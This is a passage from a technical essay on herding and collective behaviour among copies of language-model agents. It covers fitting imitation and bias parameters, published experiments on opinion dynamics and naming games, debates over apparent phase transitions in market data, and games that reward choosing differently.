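1. Start from the prompt that the deployed copies will receive, including its description of the payoffs and the form in which the crowd appears, such as a list of choices, a percentage or a price.
2. Insert an invented crowd, such as 35 buyers and 65 sellers. Call the model a few hundred times in separate conversations and record how often it buys.
3. Repeat this for splits across the whole range, from mostly sellers to mostly buyers.
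4. Repeat it with the names and order of the two options swapped, and shuffle any list of agents between calls.
5. Fit β and h to the results.
6. Do the same for several population sizes, keeping the percentages fixed.
7. Use the fitted curve to calculate the likely values of M or to simulate the population.

The fit is simple because the formula for P(+1) rearranges into a straight line:

½ ln[P(+1) / P(−1)] = βM + h

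The left side is half the log-odds of buying. Plotted against M, it should rise along a straight line with slope β and intercept h. If the points clearly bend away from a line, β and h are not enough to describe the model, but an experimenter can still simulate the population from the measured frequencies.

Swapping the labels shows how much of the lean comes from wording, but pooling the two versions can give the wrong prediction. Suppose a model has β = 2 and also prefers whichever option is labeled "yes", with a lean of 1. If labels change at random between calls, the slope of the pooled response at an even split is 2 × (1 − tanh² 1), or 0.84, which predicts a balanced population. But if every deployed copy sees the same labels, more than 99% will choose "yes". Fitting the two versions separately and using the one that matches the deployment is safer.

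Some calls should also leave out the crowd entirely, to measure shared response alone.

### From a table of choices to a prediction

In an invented example, a platform will run 101 copies of a model, and each copy will see what the other 100 have chosen. An experimenter calls the model 400 times at each of five splits of those 100 choices.

| Buyers among the other 100 | M | Times the model buys, out of 400 | Half the log-odds |
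|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.6 | 48 | −1.00 |
| 35 | −0.3 | 124 | −0.40 |
| 50 | 0 | 240 | 0.20 |
| 65 | +0.3 | 333 | 0.80 |
| 80 | +0.6 | 377 | 1.40 |

The last column rises by 0.6 whenever M rises by 0.3, so β is 2. The column's value at an even split is 0.2, so h is 0.2. With 2,000 calls, the 95% margin of error is about 0.17 for β and 0.06 for h. That is precise enough here, because β is far above 1 and there would be a second peak for any lean h below 0.53. If β were 1.05, the experimenter would need about 12,000 calls to distinguish it from 1.

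Putting these values into the Curie-Weiss equation gives peaks at M = +0.97 and M = −0.93, with an unstable point at −0.20. A population that starts with more than about 40% buyers should therefore end with nearly 99% buyers, and one that starts with fewer should end with about 96% sellers.

With only 101 copies, chance can carry a run across that boundary. If the copies update one at a time from an even split, about 2% of runs will end with a majority of sellers, so you would expect to see the second peak only about once in 50 runs. If 40 copies start as buyers, about half of the runs will end with a majority of sellers.

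Suppose that with 1,000 other agents in the prompt, the same percentages give β = 1.2 and the same lean. At that β, a second peak exists only if the lean is below 0.06, so the larger population should have a single peak, at +0.83. The experimenter therefore has to repeat the measurement at different population sizes.

### The first measurements

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia made the first measurements of this kind, on ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. In each call, they listed each other agent's current choice and asked the model which option it wanted to support. The options were the letters k and z, so the model had no reason to prefer either. The agents had no memory, and the prompt did not mention their own current choice.

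With 50 agents, the tanh curve fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against small majorities. More capable models had steeper curves. The researchers then started populations of 50 agents from an even split, with 20 runs for each of five models. Each agent had an average of ten turns per run. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached complete agreement every time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Llama 3 70B moved towards agreement but did not reach it before the runs ended.

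For most models, β fell once the group became large enough. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia used this decline to estimate each model's critical group size, above which complete agreement becomes practically unreachable. Complete agreement requires β to exceed about ½ ln N, rather than just 1, because the population has to settle so close to unanimity that ordinary fluctuations can convert the last few dissenters. The last two columns of this table follow from the ½ ln N formula and the Curie-Weiss equation.

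| Model | Critical group size | β at that size | Share on the larger side at that β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 | 1.7 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | About 80 | 2.2 | 99% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 | 3.5 | 99.9% |

A group slightly above its critical size thus still herds almost completely. For a market operator, 79 of 80 agents selling is practically the same as all 80 selling. Herding through imitation disappears only when β falls below 1, which happens at a larger size, if at all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β stayed above even the stricter threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study.

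The labels made a large difference. When the options were "yes" and "no", the models strongly preferred "yes". Swapping the labels at random did not fix this. The resulting curve no longer rose steadily with M or reached 0 and 1 at the ends. The wording of the prompt mattered less for the most capable models, but two of five wordings gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve that tanh did not fit.

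### Why the response weakens in large groups

The decline in β could mean that a majority influences models less in a large group, or that models have trouble identifying the majority in a long list. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested the second explanation by asking models only for the most frequent letter in a sequence. With 501 letters and a split no more uneven than 60–40, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4o 76%. GPT-3.5 Turbo barely follows a majority in the opinion task, so the researchers concluded that the decline comes from the social nature of the prompt and not simply from poor counting.

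Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, reached a different conclusion by repeating the opinion task with six models, most of them newer.

| Model | How β changes as the list grows |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Stays at its maximum |
| GLM-5.2 | Stays at its maximum |
| DeepSeek-chat | Stays near 1.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Falls slowly |
| GPT-4o | Falls |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Falls |

Every model followed a 75–25 majority perfectly, however long the list was. Some models found weak majorities harder to follow as the list grew. Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 counted perfectly, so they have no critical size. DeepSeek-chat has none either, because its β does not decline as the list grows, though it is much lower than the value of about 7 measured for GPT-4o.

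Itkin then added the totals for each option to GPT-4o's prompt, and the decline disappeared. This is strong evidence that GPT-4o's difficulty is in getting the count from the list. Itkin also asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, and its answers did not get worse as the list grew. This and the earlier counting test suggest that GPT-4o can usually find the majority when that is the whole task, but does so less reliably when it has to choose an opinion.

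For the older models that declined, Itkin estimated critical sizes of about 900 to 1,600. These can't be compared with the sizes of 30, 80 and 1,000, because Itkin looked for the point where β falls to 1. Itkin also warns that the method overestimates β in small groups.

Markets and platforms often show a price, a percentage or a count of likes, so the model doesn't have to read a list. An operator therefore can't assume that copies will stop imitating one another just because there are many of them.

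De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues measured three more recent models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, in groups of 20 to 500. Even with lists, β generally stayed about the same or rose slightly as the groups grew, while the lean tended to shrink, perhaps because the list of opinions took up more of the prompt. A higher β and a smaller lean both make it easier for a majority to last on the side the model does not favour.

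### Testing the predicted boundary

Measuring β and h is useful only if their values predict what a real group of agents does. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from gun control versus gun rights to cats versus dogs. For each model and pair, they fitted β and h, then used the Curie-Weiss equation to calculate whether the unfavoured side could hold a lasting majority.

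The equation predicted that a majority on the unfavoured side could last in more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. The researchers then picked 20 random pairs for each model and started ten groups per pair with 95% of agents on the unfavoured side. The calculated boundary separated the pairs where that majority lasted from those where the group returned to its favoured side.

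β and h also predict how many fixed agents it takes to overturn a majority. Suppose agents that always sell join the invented population of 101 copies. The copies see these agents as part of the crowd, so the M they see is lower than the M among the copies alone. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, a majority of buyers collapses after about 29 such agents join. Overturning a majority of sellers takes only about 11 agents that always buy, because the copies already lean toward buying. In both cases, the new majority remains after the added agents leave.

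De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues ran this experiment with 50 ordinary agents, gradually changing the number of fixed ones. The measured tipping points clustered around the predicted values across all models. In one demonstration, 35 fixed agents permanently changed the majority opinion of a Gemma group on a contested question about gender. Even 225 fixed agents had no lasting effect on a question about renewable energy and fossil fuels, where the equation allows only one stable majority.

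The prediction applies to a particular prompt. The researchers tried five introductions to the same list, presenting the other agents, for example, as peers, survey respondents or participants in a discussion. The tanh shape held for all five, but β and h changed enough that a majority for the unfavoured option might be able to last with one introduction but not with another.

They also found that most models lean the same way on most topics, especially models from the same family. Replacing some copies with a different model therefore might not balance the population.

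### When the lean is stronger than the neighbours

Agents can also agree without influencing one another much. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed copies of three small models on square grids. Each agent saw whether its four neighbours were in state "yes" or "no" and chose its own state. De Nobili recorded every choice and fitted

½ ln[P(yes) / P(no)] = h + Jk

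where k is the number of "yes" neighbours minus the number of "no" neighbours, and J is the pull of each neighbour. This is the rule of the two-dimensional Ising model, a magnet in which atoms on a grid align with their nearest neighbours. Without a lean, the grid has a phase transition at J = 0.44. For an agent with four neighbours, that corresponds to a β of 1.76, since an agent's neighbours can form a local majority that differs from the population's.

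In all three models, the lean was much stronger than the pull of a neighbour. Llama 3.1 8B had the strongest pull, 0.35 at the lowest temperature, but its lean at that temperature was 2.8. With those values, an agent surrounded by four "no" neighbours would still choose "yes" about 94% of the time. Phi-4-mini had almost no pull at any temperature. Mistral 7B's lean was still so strong at a temperature of 3.2 that nearly all its agents agreed.

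Raising the temperature therefore changed the populations gradually, as the copies' shared preference weakened. There was no critical temperature at which imitation stopped sustaining a majority.

In the Ising model, fluctuations peak near the critical point, and the height of the peak grows as L^1.75, where L is the number of agents along one side of the grid. De Nobili measured exponents of 1.02 for Llama, 1.75 for Phi-4-mini and 2.01 for Mistral. Phi-4-mini matched the Ising value, but its agents barely react to their neighbours, so they cannot produce an Ising transition. De Nobili attributes the match to coincidence, because Phi-4-mini's lean drops sharply over a narrow range of temperatures, which also produces a tall peak in fluctuations.

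De Nobili also reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no" in half of the runs. At the temperature where fluctuations peaked, Llama populations had an M of about 0.8 in one half of the runs and −0.8 in the other. Combining all the runs in one histogram would produce two clear peaks, caused mainly by the swap.

The labels probably cause part of the lean, since "yes" and "no" had distorted the earlier measurements. The same models might imitate their neighbours more visibly with neutral labels. The experiment took about a billion model calls, whereas Itkin measured models one call at a time and simulated the populations, which cost only a few dollars.

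### Predicting a tipping point in advance

A stricter test is to measure a single agent before running the groups. Fukushima (2026) did this in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, using groups of 32 agents that judged whether climate claims were true. In each round, every agent wrote a short message, read messages from some of the others and judged the claim again.

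Fukushima made 31,824 separate calls to Llama 3.1 8B with different mixtures of messages. The log-odds of a correct answer were close to a weighted sum of the messages for each side, plus a lean that depended on the claim. Each message counted for less as the number of messages grew. From these measurements, Fukushima predicted that a group could not settle on a wrong answer if its members read messages from fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 agents on average, and recorded the prediction before running any groups.

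The prediction failed. Across 1,414 runs, groups often settled on the wrong answer no matter how few messages their members read. Even when 24 of the 32 agents started with the correct answer, the correct side won only 28% to 45% of the time.

The main error was in the model's lean before it read any messages. On average, it had a 72% chance of answering the calibration claims correctly, but only a 54% to 63% chance for the four claims in the group experiment. When Fukushima used each claim's own lean and kept the original message weights, the simulations reproduced the results fairly well, with a typical error of 0.09 in the final share of correct agents.

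The experiment was also too short to test the original prediction cleanly. The prediction is for where a group ends up after unlimited time, but these groups had only eight rounds, and groups change slowly near a tipping point. In simulations that kept the lean from the calibration claims, 67% of groups that started mostly wrong were still wrong after eight rounds, even though their members read slightly fewer messages than the predicted threshold. A prediction for a short deployment should come from a simulation of the same length.

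Llama's lean depended on how a claim was worded. Fukushima negated the four false claims, which made them true. The groups favoured agreeing with both versions, so they ended up mostly wrong about the originals and almost entirely right about the negated claims. On a trading platform, asking "Should you buy?" and "Should you sell?" could also produce different leans in the same copies.

The method worked much better with Qwen3 8B. Fukushima measured the model's response to each claim separately, then ran groups on eight claims at two average message counts. The theory correctly predicted whether a group would have one stable outcome or two in 15 of 16 conditions. In the 11 conditions where a tipping point appeared, the predicted and observed starting shares differed by 0.04 on average. Fukushima collected all the single-agent data before running these groups but calculated the final predictions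 afterwards, without using the group results.

### When agents remember past encounters

A lean measured on the first choice can also mislead if agents later react to a record of past rounds. Researchers have studied this in naming games, where agents meet in random pairs and each proposes a name. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran this game with groups of 24 agents, all using the same model. Each agent saw a record of its last five encounters but did not know it belonged to a larger group. With ten names available, the groups agreed on one name within about 15 rounds for three of the four models, while groups using Llama 2 70B took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

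Groups often favoured a particular name even when individual agents had no initial preference. In one case with two names, agents chose each about equally often in their first and second encounters. They nearly always repeated a name that had matched and nearly always switched after a mismatch. By the third encounter, agents had different records, and the model treated the two names differently. After one mixed record, it chose the name M 85% of the time, but when the names in that record were swapped, it chose the other name 45% of the time. Repeated encounters turned this difference into a group-wide preference.

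To predict such outcomes, an experimenter has to measure the model's response to each possible record instead of to each crowd split. With two names and five remembered encounters, there are 1,024 full records. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) obtained the probability of each name for every record and used these probabilities to simulate populations far too large to run with real model calls.

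The simulations covered four models and 11 pairs of words. Interaction could strengthen or reverse the agents' individual preference, or create a preference where they had none. Llama agents, for instance, individually preferred one of two words, but groups of six or more usually settled on the other. As the population grew, one word won more often, and above a certain size it won every time the group reached agreement. That size was as small as 2 for one combination of model and word pair and around 10,000 for another.

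A small experiment could therefore find two peaks across repeated runs where a large population would have only one. This agrees with the effect of a slight lean in the Brock-Durlauf model, except that here the lean may not appear until agents have a history.

De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, reduced a simpler version of the game to two measured rates. In this version, a listener hears a word and answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, both agents discard all their other words. Let π be the chance of a yes when the word is already on the listener's list, and φ the chance when it is not. For two competing words in an infinite population, an even division is unstable, and one word takes over, if

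3π − 2φ − 1 > 0

With Phi-3 14B at a temperature of 2, π was about 0.30 and φ was close to zero, so the formula gives −0.1 and predicts no agreement. Groups of 150 still agreed. De Nobili and colleagues suggest that the groups were too small to show the predicted failure and that the rates changed during the runs. This case therefore does not settle whether the threshold holds.

Temperature also affected the models differently. Raising it from near zero to 2 made Llama 3.1 8B take about four times as long to agree, but made no measurable difference for Mistral 7B. Phi-3 was slowest at the lowest temperature because its agents built up long lists of words before discarding any.

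### What these tasks leave out

Most of these experiments have no payoff, and the naming games reward agents for agreeing, so no agent loses money by joining the majority. A model that copies the opinions in a list may still sell when told that too many others are buying. Its β could therefore be smaller in a market than in an opinion task, or even negative. Experiments on games that penalize crowding have to measure β under those payoffs.

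These experiments also involved less reasoning than many deployed agents use. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it to a minimum, and Fukushima asked for snap judgements. Reasoning made copies more alike in Foster's experiments, and it could change how they respond to a crowd.

In a market where agents see only the price, β depends on the market as well as the model. It equals the change in price per unit of M multiplied by the change in the agent's half log-odds per dollar. Suppose each $1 rise in the price raises a trend-following agent's half log-odds of buying by 0.05. If the price moves by $10 times M, β is 0.5 and the population stays balanced. In a thinner market where the price moves by $30 times M, β is 1.5 and the same agents herd.

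Itkin found this dependence while trying to reproduce results from TwinMarket, the simulated stock market. Itkin recorded trading decisions by DeepSeek and GPT-4o, which tended to follow recent trends and other traders' choices, and fitted a simple rule to those decisions. Simulated traders using this rule did not produce the frequent extreme price changes seen in real markets when orders had a moderate effect on the price, but they did when Itkin made the price respond more strongly to orders.

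## Telling a real transition from something that looks like one

Two peaks can appear because individuals imitate each other or because they respond alike to the same influence. The way researchers select their data can also produce two peaks by itself, as critics showed for a well-known finding about the US stock market.

### Two phases in the stock market

Plerou, Gopikrishnan and Stanley, in *Symmetry Breaking in Stock Demand*, studied the 116 most actively traded US stocks in 1994 and 1995. For every 15-minute window, they calculated the order imbalance, which is the number of shares in buyer-initiated trades minus the number in seller-initiated trades. They also calculated the noise intensity, which is how far the sizes of individual trades typically were from their average in that window, counting purchases as positive and sales as negative.

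Across all windows, the distribution of the imbalance had one peak near zero. Plerou and colleagues then sorted the windows by noise intensity. At low intensity the distribution still had one peak, but above a critical intensity it had two, one for mostly buying and one for mostly selling. They compared this change to a phase transition in a magnet and published the result in *Nature* in 2003 as evidence that markets have two phases.

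*Comment on "Two-phase behavior of financial markets"*, by Potters and Bouchaud, showed that sorting windows by noise intensity could produce the second peak by itself. Noise intensity partly measures the size of the imbalance, so windows with high noise intensity probably have large imbalances, and most of them will be far to the buying or selling side.

Coin flips show the same effect. If 100 agents each flip a fair coin to decide whether to buy, then over 10,000 rounds, about 570 rounds will have at least 60 agents on the same side. A histogram of only those rounds has two peaks, with nothing between 41 and 59 buyers.

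In the example that Potters and Bouchaud worked out, the selection is less exact. The imbalance x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and y is a noisy estimate of its size:

y = bx² + noise

Here b is positive and the noise has variance s². Among cases with the same y, the probability of x is proportional to

exp[−x²/2 − (bx² − y)²/(2s²)]

The first term favours values of x near zero, while the second favours values whose square is close to y/b. Setting the derivative to zero shows that there is one peak, at x = 0, as long as y is no larger than s²/(2b). Above that critical value, there are two:

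x = ±√[(y − s²/(2b))/b]

With b = 1 and s = 1, the critical value is 0.5.

| Estimated size y | Peaks in x |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | ±0.5 |
| 1.5 | ±1 |
| 4.5 | ±2 |

This looks like a phase transition, but x is just a random number from a bell curve, and no population of traders is involved.

In the stock data, the separation between the peaks grew in direct proportion to the difference between the noise intensity and its critical value, not to the square root of that difference. Potters and Bouchaud noted that the same mechanism produces this proportional growth if the distribution of the imbalance has a sharp point at zero, which is more realistic than a bell curve.

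### Why large trades produce the pattern

Noise intensity rises with the size of the imbalance because large trades increase both. Suppose a window contains nine trades of 100 shares and one of 10,000. The imbalance will be between 9,100 and 10,900 shares in the direction of the large trade. The noise intensity will be about 1,800 shares, compared with at most 100 if all ten trades were of 100 shares. Selecting windows with high noise intensity therefore selects windows with a large trade, and the imbalances in these windows form two peaks even if a coin flip decides the direction of every trade.

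In *Statistical Properties of Demand Fluctuation in the Financial Market*, Matia and Yamasaki (2005) simulated trades whose directions and sizes were all independent. They got two peaks only when trade sizes followed a power law, which makes very large trades far more common than a bell curve does. In New York Stock Exchange data from 2001 and 2002, they found the same two peaks and a correlation of 0.69 between noise intensity and average trade size. They concluded that the pattern is not evidence for or against a phase transition in the market.

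Plerou and colleagues replied in 2005 in *Two phase behaviour and the distribution of volume*. According to Wang and Guhr (2018), in *Local fluctuations of the signed traded volumes and the dependencies of demands*, the reply is consistent with the critics' explanation but argues that the two states still matter for prices. The price stays close to a local equilibrium when traders buy or sell about as many shares as the market can readily absorb, and moves a lot when they trade far more.

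The pattern is easy to reproduce. Wang and Guhr found it again in 496 US stocks in 2008. It is less consistent in price changes. In *Note on two phase phenomena in financial markets* (2008), Jiang, Cai and colleagues looked for it in six half-year records of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index and found a clear change from one peak to two in only one.

That record also had the most extreme price changes. When Jiang and colleagues simulated changes of similar sizes with random directions, two peaks appeared only over windows of 3 to 15 minutes, whereas in the real index they appeared over windows of 75 to 125 minutes. Random directions therefore do not fully explain the real record, and Jiang and colleagues could not explain the difference.

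An experimenter with a population of copies can avoid this problem by counting each agent once, whatever the size of its order, and including every round. The experimenter can safely sort rounds by something settled before the agents chose, such as the headline they read. Sorting them by trading volume or the size of the price change could create two peaks.

### Films and elections without imitation

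The film revenues that Sinha and Raghavendra cited in support of their model have two peaks without any special selection. But later work by Sinha and others shows that the peaks can arise without imitation.

Pan and Sinha (2010), in *The statistical laws of popularity*, split a film's opening revenue into the number of theatres showing it and the income per theatre. Across films, the distribution of income per theatre had one peak, while the distribution of the number of theatres had two. The two peaks in revenue therefore come from how widely films open, which theatres decide before audiences have seen them.

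Chakrabarti and Sinha (2013), in *'Hits' emerge through self-organized coordination in collective response of free agents*, estimated that about 61% of films belong to a group that typically opens in about 18 theatres, and the rest to a group that typically opens in about 2,500. They then built a model in which theatres never react to one another. One new film arrives at a time, and all theatres share the same prediction of how much it will earn. Each theatre compares that prediction with the income from the film it is showing. If the new film looks better by an amount z, the theatre switches with probability

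z / (C + z)

where C is the cost of switching, and both z and C are measured relative to the average film's income. If the new film looks worse, the theatre keeps its current one.

Suppose 2,700 of 3,000 theatres are showing a film that earns 80% of the average. If the next film looks likely to earn the average, z is 0.2, and at C = 0.0001 nearly all 2,700 theatres will switch. If it looks likely to earn only 60%, none will, so the film can open in at most the other 300. When C is 1, only about 17% of the 2,700 theatres switch to the better film. Theatres then end up showing many different films, which makes their decisions less alike.

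In simulations, the number of theatres had two peaks when the cost was low and one when it was high enough. The two peaks remained even with a million theatres. Shared response alone can therefore take a population from one peak to two as a parameter changes, and keep both peaks as the population grows.

The election data allow an even simpler explanation, because each district has different voters. If everyone voted independently, with a 65% chance of voting Democratic in half of the districts and a 35% chance in the other half, the distribution of the Democratic share across districts would have two peaks. Neighbours may also persuade one another, but we cannot tell from the vote shares alone how much of the difference between districts comes from persuasion.

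### Tests to fix in advance

Experiments with copies can separate the two causes, imitation and shared response, more directly than field data can. In the table, "imitation" means that copies respond to the crowd at a strength above the threshold and have little built-in lean, and "shared response" means that copies do not react to one another.

| Test | Result expected from imitation | Result expected from shared response |
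|---|---|---|
| Hide the crowd's choices | Agreement falls | Agreement stays the same |
| Swap the option labels | Either option can still win | The majority changes options if the labels caused the lean |
| Restart from opposite majorities with the same input | Each run stays on its starting side | All runs end with about the same split |
| Increase N with the same input | Restarted runs still form two peaks | One peak becomes narrower |
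| Change the input after a majority forms | The majority can last | The split changes immediately |

Before collecting data, the experimenter should decide how many runs to do, which rounds to count and what counts as two peaks. For the last of these, one option is Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the data are from the closest one-peaked distribution. Chakrabarti and Sinha applied it to the film data and rejected a single peak for the number of theatres but not for income per theatre. The test does not show what caused the peaks.

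**Hiding the crowd.** It is better to show every copy an even split than to delete the crowd from the prompt, because deleting it also changes the prompt in other ways. With β = 1.5 and a lean of 0.1, showing an even split would cut the share on the favoured side from about 95% to 55%, so imitation accounts for about 40 percentage points. In a market, the experimenter must also replace the price with one that does not respond to the copies' orders, since the real price contains information about the crowd.

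A test that swaps the labels needs a separate histogram for each labelling, because pooling the results would have produced two peaks in De Nobili's lattice study. If copies prefer buying itself, rather than the word "buy" or the first option in the list, the swap will not change the majority, even though that preference would still be a shared response.

Restarting from opposite majorities is the most direct test for a second stable outcome. An experimenter could start five runs with 90% buyers and five with 90% sellers, all with the same input. If the starting majority had no effect on which side won, all ten runs would end on their starting side with a probability of at most 1 in 1,024.

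The restart test can still miss imitation or suggest it where there is none. If copies lean strongly towards one option, they may all return to it even though they imitate each other. Copies that tend to repeat their own last choice will preserve a starting majority without imitation. To check for this, the experimenter can rerun the test with the other copies' choices hidden but each copy's own record still visible.

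Changing the population size can help show whether a transition is real. If copies with no lean do not react to one another, increasing their number from 100 to 1,600 cuts the standard deviation of M from 0.10 to 0.025. If they imitate one another with β = 1.5, restarted runs end near +0.86 or −0.86 at both sizes. The input has to stay fixed, because isolated copies that receive varying inputs can also change from one peak to two as N grows. Testing several sizes also helps detect populations like Kirman's ants, whose two peaks merge when the population is large.

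**Measuring how long a majority lasts.** Suppose good news gives copies a lean of +0.1 towards buying, and later bad news changes it to −0.1. Isolated copies go from 55% buyers to 45% as soon as they read the bad news. Copies that imitate with β = 1.5 and have settled at 95% buyers fall only to about 90%, and in a large population they can stay there for a very long time. A long-lasting majority is weaker evidence of a transition if the input did not change, since a shared lean without imitation would sustain it just as long.

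Not all of these tests work for agents that avoid the crowd, because agents that change sides every round will not stay with a starting majority. Showing them an even split still works, because it should stop the group from swinging between sides.

### Choosing a baseline for independence

Fair coin flips are only one possible baseline for independent choice. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show how much the choice of baseline matters in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They studied whether different AI models give the same answers more often than expected, using benchmark results from 72 language models on one set of questions and 451 models on another.

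A common baseline uses only the models' overall accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly. If they are independent, both are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time, so their results match on 52% of questions.

Now suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. Overall accuracy is still 60%, but the models' results match more often, even if the models are independent within each group.

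| Questions | Both right | Both wrong | Results match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81% | 1% | 82% |
| Hard | 9% | 49% | 58% |
| All | 45% | 25% | 70% |

Agreement exceeds the first baseline by 18 percentage points, but the excess disappears when the baseline includes difficulty. When Jo and colleagues added difficulty to the baseline for the real benchmarks, the estimated correlations fell substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

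The estimate also depends on which models are in the sample, because researchers usually infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. Suppose ten copies all answer one question correctly and another incorrectly. If we judge difficulty by these copies alone, the first question looks trivial and the second impossible, so we should expect the copies to agree completely.

If we add ten unrelated models, each with a 50% chance of answering either question correctly, the estimated chances become about 75% and 25%. Two independent models with those chances would match 62.5% of the time, so the copies now show 37.5 percentage points of excess agreement, although their answers have not changed. Jo and colleagues found the same effect in real data. OpenAI's models showed little excess correlation when analysed alone, but more as other developers' models were added to the sample.

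Jo and colleagues also proved that no pattern of agreement can rule out every version of independence, because for any pattern, some set of hidden factors makes the models independent once we account for them. For example, a single hidden factor could determine the complete list of right and wrong answers. Given that factor, each model's answer is certain, so knowing one model's answer adds no information about another's.

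Jo and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which causes of agreement the baseline should include, then checking whether the result holds under other reasonable baselines. In the larger benchmark, a baseline with two kinds of ability explained more of the agreement, but the models grouped by developer or model family rather than by the kinds of questions they were good at. The researchers concluded that this baseline had removed some of the similarity they were trying to measure.

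For copies, isolated runs on the same input provide a baseline in addition to coin flips. Suppose 950 of 1,000 copies buy after a headline when they can see the crowd, and 700 buy when they cannot. The 950 buyers are 450 more than the 500 expected from fair coin flips, and this excess matters to a market operator worried about one-sided orders. For detecting imitation, the relevant excess is the 250 buyers above the isolated runs.

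### When two peaks in choices do not appear in prices

Prices are often easier to obtain than the choices of individual agents, but they can hide a two-peaked distribution. *Stationary Distributions of the Mode-switching Chiarella Model* (Kurth and Bouchaud, 2026) studies a market with two kinds of traders. Value investors push the price towards what the asset is worth, while trend followers buy after the price rises and sell after it falls. Random trades and news also move the market.

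Two quantities in the model, the trend and the mispricing, can each have a distribution with one peak or two. The trend is an average of recent price changes, and the mispricing is the gap between the price and the asset's value. Kurth and Bouchaud found that the trend can have two peaks while the mispricing has only one, contrary to what earlier researchers had claimed.

In one simulation with a trend-following strength of 5, the distribution of the trend had two peaks, one for rising prices and one for falling prices, but the distribution of the mispricing had only one. At a strength of 18, both distributions had two peaks.

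The difference is how long each trend lasts. When trend following has a strength of 5, trends reverse before the price can move far from the asset's value. Stronger trend following makes reversals exponentially rarer. In these simulations, value investors need about 20 units of time to correct most of a mispricing. Kurth and Bouchaud's scaling formula puts the lifetime of a trend at roughly 0.06 units at a strength of 5, but more than 10,000 at a strength of 18. Kurth and Bouchaud do not have an exact formula for the strength at which the second peak in mispricing appears.

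The same could happen with trading copies. Suppose each round of orders moves the price by 10 cents times M, and M alternates between +0.9 and −0.9. If each majority lasts five rounds, the price moves only 45 cents before it turns back, and noise could easily hide the pattern. If each lasts 500 rounds, the price moves $45. An experimenter looking for herding should record the agents' choices as well as the price.

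Two peaks in mispricing also do not show that the market has crossed a threshold of instability. Kurth and Bouchaud studied a case where trends change slowly and trend followers react fully to even a tiny trend. Their demand then pushes the mispricing towards +a/κ or −a/κ, where a is the strength of trend following and κ is the strength of the pull towards the asset's value. Noise spreads the mispricing around each of these points with variance σ²/(2κ), where σ² measures the noise in the price and the asset's value combined. The condition that gave isolated copies two peaks, with each centre more than one standard deviation from zero, becomes

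κ < 2a²/σ²

One set of simulations used a = 0.05 and σ² = 0.05. With these values, the mispricing has two peaks whenever κ is below 0.1, but without noise the price would settle at the asset's value whenever κ is above about 0.05. So when κ is between about 0.05 and 0.1, the mispricing has two peaks even though the market would be stable without noise.

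## Experiments in games that punish crowding

In a game that punishes crowding, copies of a model do well only if some of them choose differently from the rest. Researchers have tested whether copies can do this in pairs that answer a single question and in larger groups that play many rounds.

### Pairs of copies that gain by differing

Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a colour, a city or a month. In one version, any valid answer was acceptable. In another, two respondents earned a reward only if their answers matched, and in a third, only if their answers differed. Each model answered 12 questions 50 times in each version, in separate calls.

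The table shows how often two independent answers were the same.

| Task | Copies of one model | Two different models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 36% | 14% |
| Match the other answer | 72% | 52% | 31% |
| Differ from the other answer | 27% | 8% | 4% |

The copies responded to the reward for differing, but they still agreed with each other about seven times as often as people did. If 1,000 copies of an average model answered one of these questions, each would give the same answer as about 270 others, compared with about 40 in a group of 1,000 people.

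When the models were rewarded for giving different answers from one another, they mostly reasoned about finding an obscure answer, which works poorly if the copies all think of the same one. When any colour would do, 78% of the models' answers were blue, and when answers had to differ, 26% were teal. With months, the reward for differing raised the share of the most common answer from 23% (January) to 30% (September).

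Some models were much better than others at choosing differently when the game rewarded it. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time, and copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro 12%. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 92% or 93% of the time in all three versions, so the reward had almost no effect on how often they agreed.

Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy lowered agreement by only two percentage points, although the models wrote more about choosing at random. Raising the temperature to the highest setting each model allowed also lowered agreement, but the copies still agreed more often than people did. The same was true when each copy received a persona with the age, gender, job, ethnicity and education of one of the human participants. Personas did not help pairs of different models make different choices.

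A better method was to have each copy list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. When both copies did this, they agreed 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models without a list. When only one copy used a list, they agreed 4% of the time, as rarely as people did. An operator may therefore reduce agreement more by giving copies different procedures than by giving them all the same improved procedure.

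No copy could see another's answer in this experiment, so all of the agreement comes from shared response. Ballestero and colleagues report agreement rates rather than a distribution of M, which would require a choice between two options.

### Copies that know they face copies

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that the other players were running the same model. Each game lasted one round, and the players could not communicate. Every player stated a probability for each option, and the researchers used these to calculate expected payoffs.

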